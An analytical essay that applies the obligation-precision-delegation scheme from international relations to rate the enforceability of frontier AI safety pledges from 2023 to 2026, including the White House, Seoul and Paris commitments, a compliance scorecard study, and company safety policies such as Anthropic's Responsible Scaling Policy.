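# How obligation, precision and delegation affect the enforceability of frontier AI commitments

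## How commitments are classified by obligation, precision and delegation

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models have made many promises about safety, and governments have made or obtained many more. These commitments include joint declarations, policies that companies publish about themselves, and statutory duties. Many cover the same subjects, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, guarding it against theft, and holding it back if the tests go badly. They differ in what happens when a company breaks them. If a company promises to test each new model for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon, then releases one without running the tests, the type of commitment affects who can show that the company broke its promise and what happens next.

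A commitment is enforceable when someone other than its maker can establish a breach and impose a consequence for it. Both are necessary, because outsiders cannot establish a breach if only the company's own staff know whether promised tests took place, and even a widely known breach has little effect on the company if nobody has the power to act. Courts can impose consequences, and so can organisations that expel a member or withhold a benefit.

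Enforceability is a property of the commitment, while compliance means that conduct matches the rule, whether or not the rule caused it. A company that already intended to run the tests complies with a promise to run them, even though the promise did not change its conduct. Compliance alone is therefore poor evidence that a commitment works. Better evidence is verifiable behaviour change, meaning a change in conduct that outsiders can observe and that probably would not have happened without the commitment.

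Scholars of international relations met the same problem earlier, with treaties and declarations between states. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) proposed that such commitments can vary in three ways: how far they bind (obligation), how exactly they describe the required conduct (precision), and how much authority they give to third parties (delegation). A US statute that caps emissions of a pollutant scores high on all three because it binds residents, sets a numerical limit, and lets courts and agencies interpret and enforce it. Most commitments between states score lower on at least one of the three, and the scheme is designed to identify which.

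### The three dimensions

Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds an actor. For Abbott and colleagues, being legally bound means that the actor's conduct is open to scrutiny under the general rules, procedures and discourse of law. A state that breaks a binding treaty and injures another owes reparation, and the injured state may bring a claim or take proportionate countermeasures. Under a non-binding declaration, the injured state can only make a moral case and apply political pressure. Once a rule is law, a government also cannot defend its conduct purely by appealing to its interests, and has to argue about the rule's text, purpose and exceptions.

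Obligation is strongest in provisions such as Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which makes a mission's archives inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be". It is weakest in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a declaration on European security whose signatories made clear that it was not an agreement under international law. Drafters have many ways to create obligations between these extremes. They can make a duty conditional, as in the climate convention, where states act only after considering their own priorities and circumstances. They can ask a state merely to "endeavor" to do something. They can also add an escape clause, which lets a party suspend or weaken its commitment in stated circumstances.

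How much an escape clause weakens a commitment depends largely on who judges the circumstances. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The European Convention on Human Rights also lets states restrict certain rights in an emergency, but this clause weakens the treaty far less because its terms are fairly exact and a court supervises its use.

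Precision is the degree to which a rule states unambiguously what conduct it requires, allows or forbids. A precise set of rules must also be free of contradictions. The labour agreement attached to the North American Free Trade Agreement is imprecise because it requires the parties to "provide for high labor standards" but leaves them to work out what that means. Some treaty provisions are so general that nobody can meaningfully assess compliance. Negotiators usually leave provisions this vague on purpose, not through bad drafting.

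Delegation is the degree to which third parties may interpret, monitor, apply, enforce or add to a rule. A court with binding jurisdiction is the familiar example, and delegation is stronger if private parties as well as governments can bring claims. Delegation also covers administrative work. The World Bank, for example, writes detailed policies on environmental assessment, which become binding on a borrower once they enter a loan agreement. Its Inspection Panel supervises compliance, often after private complaints. Goldstein, Kahler and colleagues, in their *Introduction* to the journal issue in which the scheme appeared, list monitoring among the functions that parties can delegate. This matters for AI because much of the evidence about a model is held by the company that built it.

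A single rating for delegation hides a lot. In *The Concept of International Delegation*, Bradley and Kelley (2008) distinguish eight kinds of authority that an international body may receive: making law, deciding disputes, regulating, monitoring and enforcing, setting the agenda, researching and advising, implementing policy, and passing its powers on to another body. A theory about delegation to courts may not apply to inspectors. Bradley and Kelley add that the extent of a delegation also depends on its legal effect and on how independent the body is, so any rating should note what the third party may do.

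Abbott and colleagues give a ladder of indicators for each dimension, with separate ladders for the two sides of delegation. Grouped into three levels, the rungs come out roughly like this:

| Level | Obligation | Precision | Delegation: disputes | Delegation: rule-making and implementation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Unconditional duty, in language that shows an intent to be legally bound | Only narrow questions of interpretation | Courts or arbitrators whose decisions bind | Binding regulations, at the very top with central enforcement |
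| Moderate | Binding form, but with reservations, contingent duties, escape clauses or merely hortatory wording | Substantial but limited questions of interpretation, or broad areas of discretion | Non-binding arbitration, conciliation, mediation | Coordination standards; monitoring with publicity |
| Low | Recommendations, guidelines, or an express denial of legal force | Standards that have meaning only in a specific situation, or wording too vague to judge conduct by | Bargaining between the parties | Recommendations, confidential monitoring, a forum for talks |

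The lines between levels are a matter of judgement. The paper that introduced the scheme says that none of the dimensions can be fully measured.

### The notation and the eight combinations

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two of the five scholars who devised the scheme, introduced a shorthand for such ratings in a companion article. A capital letter stands for high, a small letter for moderate and a dash for low, which does not mean wholly absent. The profile [O,p,-], for example, describes a rule that is fully binding and moderately precise but gives little authority to outsiders. They also indicated where the lines fall for delegation. A consultative body that helps states bargain is rated with a dash. One that gathers substantial information, monitors conduct or offers non-binding arbitration is rated *d*. A *D* requires strong powers to adjudicate or independent administrative power.

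If each dimension can only be high or low, there are eight combinations. Abbott and colleagues list them with examples, in rough order from the most legalized to the least:

| Row | Profile | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | [O,P,D] | World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property; European human rights convention |
| II | [O,-,D] | Competition rules of the original European Economic Community |
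| III | [O,P,-] | US–Soviet arms control treaties; Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer |
| IV | [-,P,d] | Agenda 21, the action plan of the 1992 Rio conference |
| V | [O,-,-] | Vienna ozone convention; European framework convention on national minorities |
| VI | [-,-,d] | World Bank; United Nations specialised agencies |
| VII | [-,P,-] | Helsinki Final Act; technical standards |
| VIII | [-,-,-] | Spheres of influence; balance of power |

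Rows IV and VI carry a small *d* because the original table lists their delegation as high but notes that it is really moderate. Courts and court-like bodies almost never oversee rules that have no legal force. The table's split between high and low distorts other cases too. For example, it lists the Helsinki Final Act as highly precise, but the accompanying text calls it moderately precise, which would be [-,p,-] in the three-level notation.

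The order of the rows gives the most weight to obligation, then to delegation, then to precision. Obligation comes first because it connects a commitment to the rest of the legal system, with its claims, defences and remedies. Delegation outranks precision because third-party interpretation is central to how legal institutions work, and because an interpreter with authority can make a vague rule precise later. The weighting is loose, however. Abbott and colleagues decline to say that everything in row IV is more legalized than everything in row V, and they think one might reasonably put the Helsinki Final Act above the vaguer arrangements of row VI. They want the table read as an indication, and the letters of a profile should not be added up to get a score.

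In this vocabulary, "hard law" is high on all three dimensions, or at least on obligation and delegation, and "soft law" is weaker on one or more. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) reports that many legal scholars instead distinguish only between binding and non-binding instruments, and that some deny soft law can exist, since law by definition binds. Under this binary distinction, the Vienna ozone convention is hard law. Under the three-part definition it is [O,-,-], a binding treaty whose main commitments are too general to require much in particular. Shaffer and Pollack find the three-part definition more useful for understanding what parties choose when they draft. It is also more useful for assessing enforceability, which depends only partly on whether a commitment is binding.

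### Vague rules and who interprets them

Precision has a low weight because a promise doesn't always have to be exact before anyone can hold its maker to it. How exact it must be depends on who interprets it.

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is a rule, because the legislature decides in advance which conduct is unacceptable. "Do not drive recklessly" is a standard, which a court applies afterwards to the facts of the case. A standard gives people less notice of what is prohibited, but it covers conduct that the drafters never thought of. The Sherman Act, the basic US antitrust statute, sets a standard. It prohibits conspiracies "in restraint of trade" and leaves courts and agencies to decide what those are, which they have done in an increasingly precise body of precedent. European competition law combines a rule with a standard. It prohibits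 price-fixing by name, because its drafters could foresee it, and adds a general ban on agreements that distort competition to cover cases they could not foresee.

Abbott and colleagues regard many arrangements with vague terms but a strong interpreter as virtually equal to full legalization, and they rank a precise and binding treaty without an interpreter below them. The interpreter matters in hard cases, because the actors a norm governs usually interpret it themselves when no third party has authority. Between states, no legislature can overturn a self-serving reading. A company under a bare duty to take reasonable care, enforced by a court, may well have less freedom than a company with forty pages of detailed procedures that it alone interprets.

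Precision matters much more when no third party interprets a commitment, because it is nearly the only thing that lets an outsider identify a breach with some hope that others will agree. Most international norms lack such an interpreter, as does any company policy that the company alone applies.

Precision is also easy to confuse with stringency, which is how much a rule demands. Abbott and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example from the legal philosopher Fred Schauer, in which drivers normally go at 50 miles per hour. A sign setting a limit of 55 is precise but doesn't change their speed. A sign that reads "drive slowly" is vague, but if the drivers take "slowly" to mean ten miles per hour below their usual speed, they will slow to 40. Drafters can also use precision to carve out exceptions and loopholes. The driving example assumes that drivers read the sign in good faith,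 but Abbott and colleagues note that for most rules, when no third party has authority to settle the meaning, general wording invites people to interpret it in their own favour.

The scheme deliberately excludes stringency and compliance. A non-binding declaration can have exactly the same content as a treaty and still differ from it in legal form. Defining legalization separately from compliance lets researchers use evidence to test whether legal form makes people obey, which remains in dispute. Abbott and colleagues expected causation to be hard to establish, because actors follow rules for many reasons besides the rules' legal status, including reciprocity and reputation.

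### Why parties choose softer forms

Abbott and Snidal's companion article gives the standard explanation for why some choose softer commitments even if hard law makes promises more credible. Hard law is harder to make and to live with, and these burdens sometimes outweigh the gain. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) sets out this reasoning at some length, drawing also on related work.

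Hard agreements take more work to conclude than soft ones, because parties who know that a text will bind them negotiate every clause, have lawyers scrutinise it and then need approval at home, often through ratification. A soft agreement skips much of this, so it can be reached sooner, which matters in a crisis. Over the long run, hard law offsets part of this saving by reducing later work, because parties spend less time renegotiating and a court or agency can fill the gaps that the drafters left.

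States are also reluctant to give up sovereignty by letting someone else decide. This reluctance grows with delegation in particular, and it is strongest on matters close to national security. Soft law leaves the parties in control of the arrangement and of their own information. It is also useful when nobody yet understands a problem well, because a party that binds itself then may find that it has promised something foolish, while a flexible arrangement gives everyone time to learn. Soft law also makes compromise easier between parties that want different things, but it puts less pressure on them to comply.

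Some of these reasons deserve more respect from an outsider than others. One party may choose a soft form because the facts are unsettled and another because it expects to break the promise, yet the two documents may look identical. The choice of form also makes results harder to compare. If parties accept hard duties mainly where they already meant to behave well, hard law will appear more effective than it is.

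Erdélyi and Goldsmith were early in applying the scheme to AI. They proposed an international AI organisation and considered how formal it should be. They saw a case for hard law because violations would be difficult to detect without great technical expertise, competition would tempt states to cheat, and one country's AI policy would affect its neighbours. But the technology was new, and states disagreed widely and were protective of anything related to security, so consensus on a binding regime was not achievable. They concluded that the organisation should start informally, with non-binding recommendations, guidelines and standards, and that a harder form seemed desirable in time.

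This argument is persuasive as a reason to start with soft commitments, but weaker as a reason to keep them. The case for soft commitments rests on conditions that should be temporary, such as ignorance and lack of common ground, while the case for hard ones rests on features of AI that will not go away by themselves. Erdélyi and Goldsmith make a similar point, but leave open whether states would ever move to hard commitments. Rapid technical change may also keep creating new uncertainty, which could keep commitments soft for a very long time.

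### The objection that the scheme is too narrow

Soon after the scheme appeared, Finnemore and Toope called its definition "unnecessarily narrow" in *Alternatives to "Legalization"* (2001). They argued that law is a broad social phenomenon embedded in practices and beliefs, and that the scheme reduces it to the formal features of treaties and tribunals. This leaves almost no room for customary law, which grows out of what states do and accept as binding.

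Finnemore and Toope also doubted that precision and delegation give law its force. States settle maritime boundaries using the vague concept of "equity", yet the results are influential and well observed. Outside Europe, human rights law works without any compulsory court. The dimensions can also conflict, since very detailed rules may deter parties who would have accepted a looser obligation. Their main objection was that the scheme identifies a legal obligation by the claims and procedures it brings into play, without explaining why anyone feels bound. They looked for the explanation in legitimacy. People tend to feel bound by rules that are clear, public and possible to perform, that officials themselves follow, and that they had some part in making.

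*Response to Finnemore and Toope* (2001), by the editors of the journal issue, argues that the critics had offered no alternative concept that was broader and still coherent. It calls for a research programme to test the critics' empirical claims.

That is a fair defence of the scheme as a tool, but it does not answer the objection about legitimacy. The narrow definition is adequate for assessing enforceability, because whether an outsider can establish a breach and act on it depends largely on formal features that anyone can look up. It is less useful for predicting conduct. Engineers may follow a safety practice because their profession respects it, even with no legal duty and no inspector, and that practice would rate low on all three dimensions. A low rating is therefore a reason to look for other causes of good behaviour and does not prove that the behaviour is bad.

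### From states to companies

Abbott and colleagues wrote about "states or other actors", so their scheme can be applied to companies, with some adjustments. The other parties to a treaty can object if one of them wants to change it, whereas a company's safety policy usually has a single author, who can revise it at any time without anyone's consent. This power works much like an escape clause that the promisor judges for itself, so it should lower the rating for obligation.

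Delegation requires a third party, such as an outside auditor, rather than a committee of the company's own employees. An auditor whom the company selects, pays and can dismiss is less independent than a public agency, and one who reports only to the company gives outsiders no evidence they could use to establish a breach.

Companies are in one respect easier to bind than states, because national courts and agencies already have jurisdiction over them. A vague standard like the Sherman Act's can work in that setting. A voluntary pledge is not automatically enforceable there. It may still have legal effects its author did not intend, for instance where the law forbids companies to deceive customers or investors, but a duty not to mislead falls well short of a duty to do what the pledge describes.

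For example, a hypothetical company announces that it intends to test every new frontier model for biological weapons risk before release, that it will not release a model whose risk is unacceptable, and that it may update this policy as the science develops. Obligation is low because the company describes its intentions, accepts no legal duty and keeps the right to change the text. Precision is moderate. "Every new frontier model" and "before release" are fairly clear, though people could dispute whether a small upgrade counts as a new model. "Unacceptable" is undefined. Delegation is low because the company runs the tests and interprets the results itself. The profile is [-,p,-].

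An outsider could establish a breach of the testing part of the pledge if a whistleblower revealed that no tests took place. A breach of the part about unacceptable risk could hardly ever be established, since the company can say that it judged the risk acceptable. The pledge does not give anyone the power to respond to either kind of breach.

If the company lets an independent institute run the tests and publish the results, and changes nothing else, the profile becomes [-,p,d]. Outsiders can see whether testing happened and what it found, but they still cannot compel anything. If instead the company defines "unacceptable" as a score above 90 percent on a named test, the profile becomes [-,P,-], and the pledge may constrain the company less than before if no model is likely to score above 60. If a legislature turns the original wording into an unconditional duty, with a regulator that can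 inspect, interpret "unacceptable" and impose fines, the profile is [O,p,D]. The wording is still just as vague, but the company no longer has the final say on what it means.

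## Pledges made to governments and at summits, 2023 to 2026

Between July 2023 and November 2026, governments collected several rounds of safety pledges from AI companies and from each other. Like the hypothetical company's promise to test for biological weapons risk, nearly all of these pledges carry little legal obligation and give outsiders little authority. They differ mostly in how precisely they describe the promised actions, so comparing them can show what precision achieves without the support of a legal duty or an outside body.

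### How the pledges rate

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The signatories promised to red-team their models (attack them to find dangerous behaviour), share information about risks, and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on each model, research societal risks, and work on society's greatest challenges.

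Obligation is low, since the companies called the commitments voluntary and said only that they intended to follow them until regulation covered the same issues. Delegation is also low, because nobody received authority to check compliance. Precision varies widely within the document. A promise to "work toward information sharing" could mean almost anything, while a promise to limit access to weights to "those whose job function requires it" is fairly clear. Overall, the commitments rate [-,p,-], and the vaguest of them rate [-,-,-].

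The July 2023 version of the White House commitments covered models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company some way behind the leaders could have released several new models that its pledge didn't cover. In September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced one.

At the first AI Safety Summit, held in the United Kingdom in November 2023, governments agreed in the Bletchley Declaration to identify shared risks and to build "respective risk-based policies across our countries". The declaration rates [-,-,-] for obligation, precision and delegation because the word "respective" leaves each government to decide its own policy. The declaration also favoured more transparency from companies, which had not signed it.

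The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were more specific. The companies agreed to assess risks across a model's life, set thresholds beyond which risk would be intolerable, and publish a safety framework by the next summit. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) examines passages that qualify these commitments. Companies assess risks before and during training "as appropriate". They develop a model further "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds", so each company judges whether it has met its own condition. They report publicly on implementation unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", which the company also judges.

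Belfield lists eight kinds of information a company could share before a large training run, including its dates, its computing power, the model's expected capability, and how many weeks outside evaluators will get. The quoted commitments don't specifically require any of these, so a signatory could share all eight or none and still claim to have done what was appropriate. But outsiders can check whether a signatory published a framework by the deadline, so Seoul is rated [-,p,-].

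Leaders and companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. It is separate from the statement issued at the February 2025 Paris summit, which is the subject of the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Under the 2026 text, published in full in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that uses no outside evaluators could therefore meet this commitment without starting to use them.

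In the firmest clause, developers commit to build mechanisms that can shut down model operations within their control, including during training and internal use. An engineer could at least check whether such a mechanism exists. The signatories also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. This promise repeats a duty companies already have in countries with such standards and has no effect in countries without them. The signatories create no new oversight body and agree only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes the lack of shared risk limits and reports that the French group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks means of enforcement. The profile is [-,-,-] except for the shutdown clause, which has a small *p*.

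Published versions of the Paris call differ, so it is not entirely clear who signed what. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and describes the document as open to new endorsements. The Dutch list, a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, making nine governments, but omits Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The host's own version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), adds verification to that list. These discrepancies show why it matters that treaties usually have a depositary, an office that keeps the authoritative text and the list of parties.

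The weakest of these pledges is an understanding between the United States and China from the same month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi, meeting in Shenzhen, had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how this will work. "Involved" could mean that a person selects each target or only that a person switched the system on. Outsiders can at least argue about the wording of the Bletchley Declaration, whereas the reports of this understanding rest on one official's account of a conversation.

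| Pledge | Date | Who promised | Profile | What fixes the rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments | July 2023 onwards | 16 companies | [-,p,-] | "voluntary"; some exact items, no monitor |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Governments | [-,-,-] | "respective" policies |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies | [-,p,-] | "as appropriate"; "only if they assess"; a deadline for frameworks |
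| Paris Call | November 2026 | Governments and companies | [-,-,-] | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| US–China understanding | November 2026 | Two presidents | [-,-,-] | "involved", in one official's account |

### What the White House signatories could show

Of the pledges covered here, only the White House commitments have a detailed public scorecard. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the commitments, and scored 16 companies on them, making 480 judgements in total. They split the promise to research societal risks into four indicators, asking whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

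The researchers used only documents that companies had published themselves by the end of 2024, and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They searched by hand and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. A company scored one point on an indicator if its documents showed that it had met it, and zero otherwise. Two researchers independently scored every pair of company and indicator and agreed on 76 percent of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people scoring by coin flip would agree on about 50 percent, so the scoring is far from arbitrary, but a good deal depended on interpretation. Wang and colleagues say that ambiguous wording was a main source of the disagreement.

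The mean score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83 percent), followed by Anthropic at 80 percent, Google at 77 percent and Microsoft at 73 percent. Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies.

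Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, a commitment meant to keep dangerous models from being stolen. The paper gives a mean of 17 percent, with eleven companies at zero, but elsewhere gives 22.9 percent. The lower figure is correct if Palantir scored zero, as the text says, and the higher one if it received full marks, as the paper's chart of scores shows. Both figures are low, and the overall mean rounds to 53 percent either way.

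A score of zero does not prove a breach, because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could have an excellent programme for detecting disloyal employees and not describe it publicly, because a description would help those employees avoid detection. Some companies may also have shared information with a government that they were not allowed to make public. The study's scores therefore depend on both what companies did and how much they chose to publish about it.

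The points also need careful interpretation. All sixteen companies got credit for joining a forum that shares safety practices because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing models. Joining a consortium requires little of a company. On vague items, the researchers awarded a point for any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

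The study's larger limitation is that it cannot show how much of the 53 percent the commitments produced, because it scored neither the same companies before July 2023 nor similar companies that never signed. Every company reported what its models could do, for example, but Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since companies advertise their products' abilities to attract customers. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 45 percent, and the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect how easy it was for each company to make the pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report six months after making a pledge, explaining what they changed because of it.

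### Whether exact wording helped

The study does allow a rough test that its authors did not run. Obligation and delegation are equally low for all eight commitments, while precision varies. If exact wording by itself makes companies comply, or at least makes them show that they comply, the exact commitments should have higher scores. Sorting the commitments takes some judgement, but the wording suggests a division like this:

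| Commitment | Indicators | Mean score | Typical wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Vaguer* | | | |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | "work toward" sharing |
| Societal risk research | 4 | 55% | "advancing privacy, protecting children" |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | "support" research and education |
| *More exact* | | | |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | "all major public releases" in scope; a list of risks to cover |
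| Model weight security | 3 | 17% or 23% | access only where a job "requires it" |
| Third-party reporting | 2 | 34% | AI systems in "existing bug bounty programs" |
| Marking of AI content | 4 | 92% | watermarks or similar for audio and images |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | a list of what reports should contain |

If every indicator counts equally and weight security is given its higher figure, the vaguer commitments average 49 percent and the more precise ones 56 percent. That lead depends on the commitment to mark AI content, where half the companies got full scores because they made no audio or image models. Without that commitment, the average for the more precise group falls to 46 percent, slightly below the vaguer group. Two of the most precisely worded commitments, on weight security and on rewards for reporting flaws, have the lowest scores in the table.

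The scores don't show that precision is useless, because other factors also affected them. Vague promises were easier to score well on because the researchers had to invent the criteria and often chose lenient ones. Precise promises also tended to be more demanding. On information sharing, all sixteen companies had joined a forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave the government's institute direct access to their models, apparently because direct access was a more stringent requirement. Secrecy lowered the scores on weight security in particular, as did the inclusion of several signatories that largely don't develop models and had few weights to guard. Eight commitments are too few to separate these effects.

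Exact wording did let outsiders reject a company's account of itself. Salesforce claimed credit for its bug bounty programme, which pays people who find security flaws. The commitment was to include AI systems in such programmes, and Salesforce did not specify that its programme covered them, so the researchers did not award the point. A pledge as vague as "protect children" would not have let them do this. Precision helped with the first half of enforceability, establishing a breach, but the second half was missing. Wang and colleagues recommend precise wording together with public verification, and their scores suggest that precise wording would achieve little without verification.

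### The Seoul deadline and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The Seoul commitments give better evidence that a pledge had an effect, because they set a deadline. Companies had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. Wildeford reported a rush of announcements from that summit in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 launched frameworks, Google DeepMind updated its existing one, and OpenAI published an account of its progress. Counting Anthropic, whose policy dated from 2023, at least eight of the sixteen signatories had a published policy around the deadline.

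Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies before they made their commitments at Seoul, so those commitments did not prompt the policies. The other five companies, spread across two continents, published the same kind of document at about the same time, just as a deadline fell due, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. They also faced other pressures, including rivals' example and the prospect of European rules, but the publication of their frameworks probably still counts as verifiable behaviour change. Whether a framework altered how anyone built or released a model is a separate question that depends on its contents, which differ greatly between companies.

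The same commitments had much less effect in a dispute over one release. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public, labelled experimental, without a model card, the document in which a company describes a model and its safety testing. It published a short card in April. In August, *Time* reported that sixty British parliamentarians had signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul pledge. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments.

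The text of the Seoul transparency commitment couldn't settle that argument, because it sets no deadline for reporting on a new model and lets the company withhold whatever it considers too sensitive. A three-week delay matters a great deal if the purpose is to let outsiders see test results before millions of people use a model, but not if the purpose is only to have the results on record. The "experimental" label raised a further problem, because a company could say that an experimental model hasn't been properly released yet, and its users might reasonably disagree. A court or regulator would have chosen an interpretation, but the critics had only a letter and the company answered only through its press office, so the dispute remained unresolved.

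A clearer deadline, such as "before or on the day that the public gains access", would have been easy to write and would have settled both the timing and the label. Google would then have had to comply or visibly fail to. The framework deadline worked for much the same reason, since anyone could check whether a document existed on a given date.

### The case for pledges and the case against

The strongest argument for these pledges is that they were made early. The White House obtained commitments from the leading American companies in the summer of 2023, when few people in government knew enough to draft a statute on dangerous model capabilities. Wildeford argues that rules written in advance for a poorly understood technology often go wrong, and that trying a practice voluntarily shows whether it is workable before a legislature makes it compulsory. In aviation, airlines adopted technical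 standards through their associations, and these standards later became the basis of federal regulation.

Pledges also give people a common vocabulary. After Seoul, companies in several countries published frameworks built around thresholds, which made it possible to compare them. Anthropic keeps a public page that matches its actions to each of its commitments, including the overlapping ones from the White House, Seoul and the G7. Wang and colleagues single out this page as a good practice that any company could copy, though they add that it doesn't show whether Anthropic met their criteria.

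Pledges can also strengthen liability claims against AI companies. Wildeford draws on work by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who argue that AI companies could already be liable under existing American tort law for harm caused by careless development. Courts deciding whether a company took reasonable care often look at what others in the industry do. If a safety practice starts as a pledge and becomes common, it can therefore become evidence against a company that skipped it. A voluntary commitment could then have legal consequences without a new statute. But this works only after someone has been harmed and can trace the harm to the company, so it is poorly suited to catastrophes. The risk of liability may also lead lawyers to keep future pledges vague.

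A company can drop a pledge whenever it becomes inconvenient. In 2018, after staff protests, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. By early 2025 it had removed that commitment, citing competition and geopolitics. Wildeford allows that the change may have been justified, but nobody outside the company had to agree to it. Competition makes such reversals more likely, because a company that spends time on safety may lose customers to rivals that don't, even if every company would prefer that all of them were careful.

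Wildeford also doubts that the aviation route suits risks of this size. Learning from disasters works when the disasters are survivable and leave time for a response. For example, a dam collapse in Austin, Pennsylvania, killed 78 people in 1911 and led to the state's first dam safety law. A pledge can also do harm if it persuades the public that companies have dealt with a problem when they have changed nothing, a danger Wang and colleagues raise too.

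Rost (2026) gives the harshest assessment, in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. Rost rated the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the leading companies' own policies as a single system, and gave it the lowest of four grades, "failing", on accountability. Accountability in this scheme requires that outsiders can see what a company does, that some body can make the company justify itself, and that the body can impose consequences. Rost found none of the three working. Rost rated both the US medical device regulator and the international nuclear inspectorate "strong".

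Rost acknowledges that these are one person's judgements. They concern the system's design, so they do not update the 2024 compliance scores. Rost is also a little too severe on the first requirement, since outsiders saw enough to score sixteen companies and to notice a missing model card. Rost's judgements on the other two requirements are hard to dispute. The Gemini episode illustrates both, because sixty legislators asked a company to explain itself and the company was free to give as brief an answer as it chose.

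Later pledges have not become firmer, which makes it less convincing to defend the early ones as a first step. The Seoul companies accepted a deadline and agreed to set thresholds, while the Paris Call, issued when models were far more capable, contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta still did not sign it, although Bessent joined the discussions. Soft commitments are supposed to attract parties that would refuse binding ones, but this one failed to attract several of the most important.

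## Company safety policies and the revision of Anthropic's pause commitment

Several companies met the Seoul deadline by publishing frontier safety policies, which describe how a company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first such policy that September. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its best-known promise, to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models.

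### Thresholds, safeguards and halts

The core of a company safety policy is a promise to apply stronger safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning a specified level of dangerous ability, and to hold the model back if the company can't apply them.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which applied from May 2025 until Anthropic rewrote the policy, set one threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first gave its models a quick check. It then did a full assessment if a model was at least four times ahead of the last fully assessed one in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms), or if six months of refinements had built up. Anthropic then had to show that the model was comfortably below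 the threshold. If it couldn't, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

Crossing the threshold triggered the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Some had to withstand persistent attempts to misuse the model, and others had to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing its weights. Anthropic expected to need 5 to 10 percent of its employees for security work. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it could not do so, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause the training of any model at least as capable. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decided whether Anthropic had met the standard.

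METR compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve include safeguards against misuse of released models, some form of oversight, and provision for updating the policy, so every company has kept the right to change its commitments. Eleven cover the theft of weights, and nine set capability thresholds. Nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, which leaves a third of the companies without a stated condition for stopping development. Six have both kinds of condition, and only Cohere has neither.

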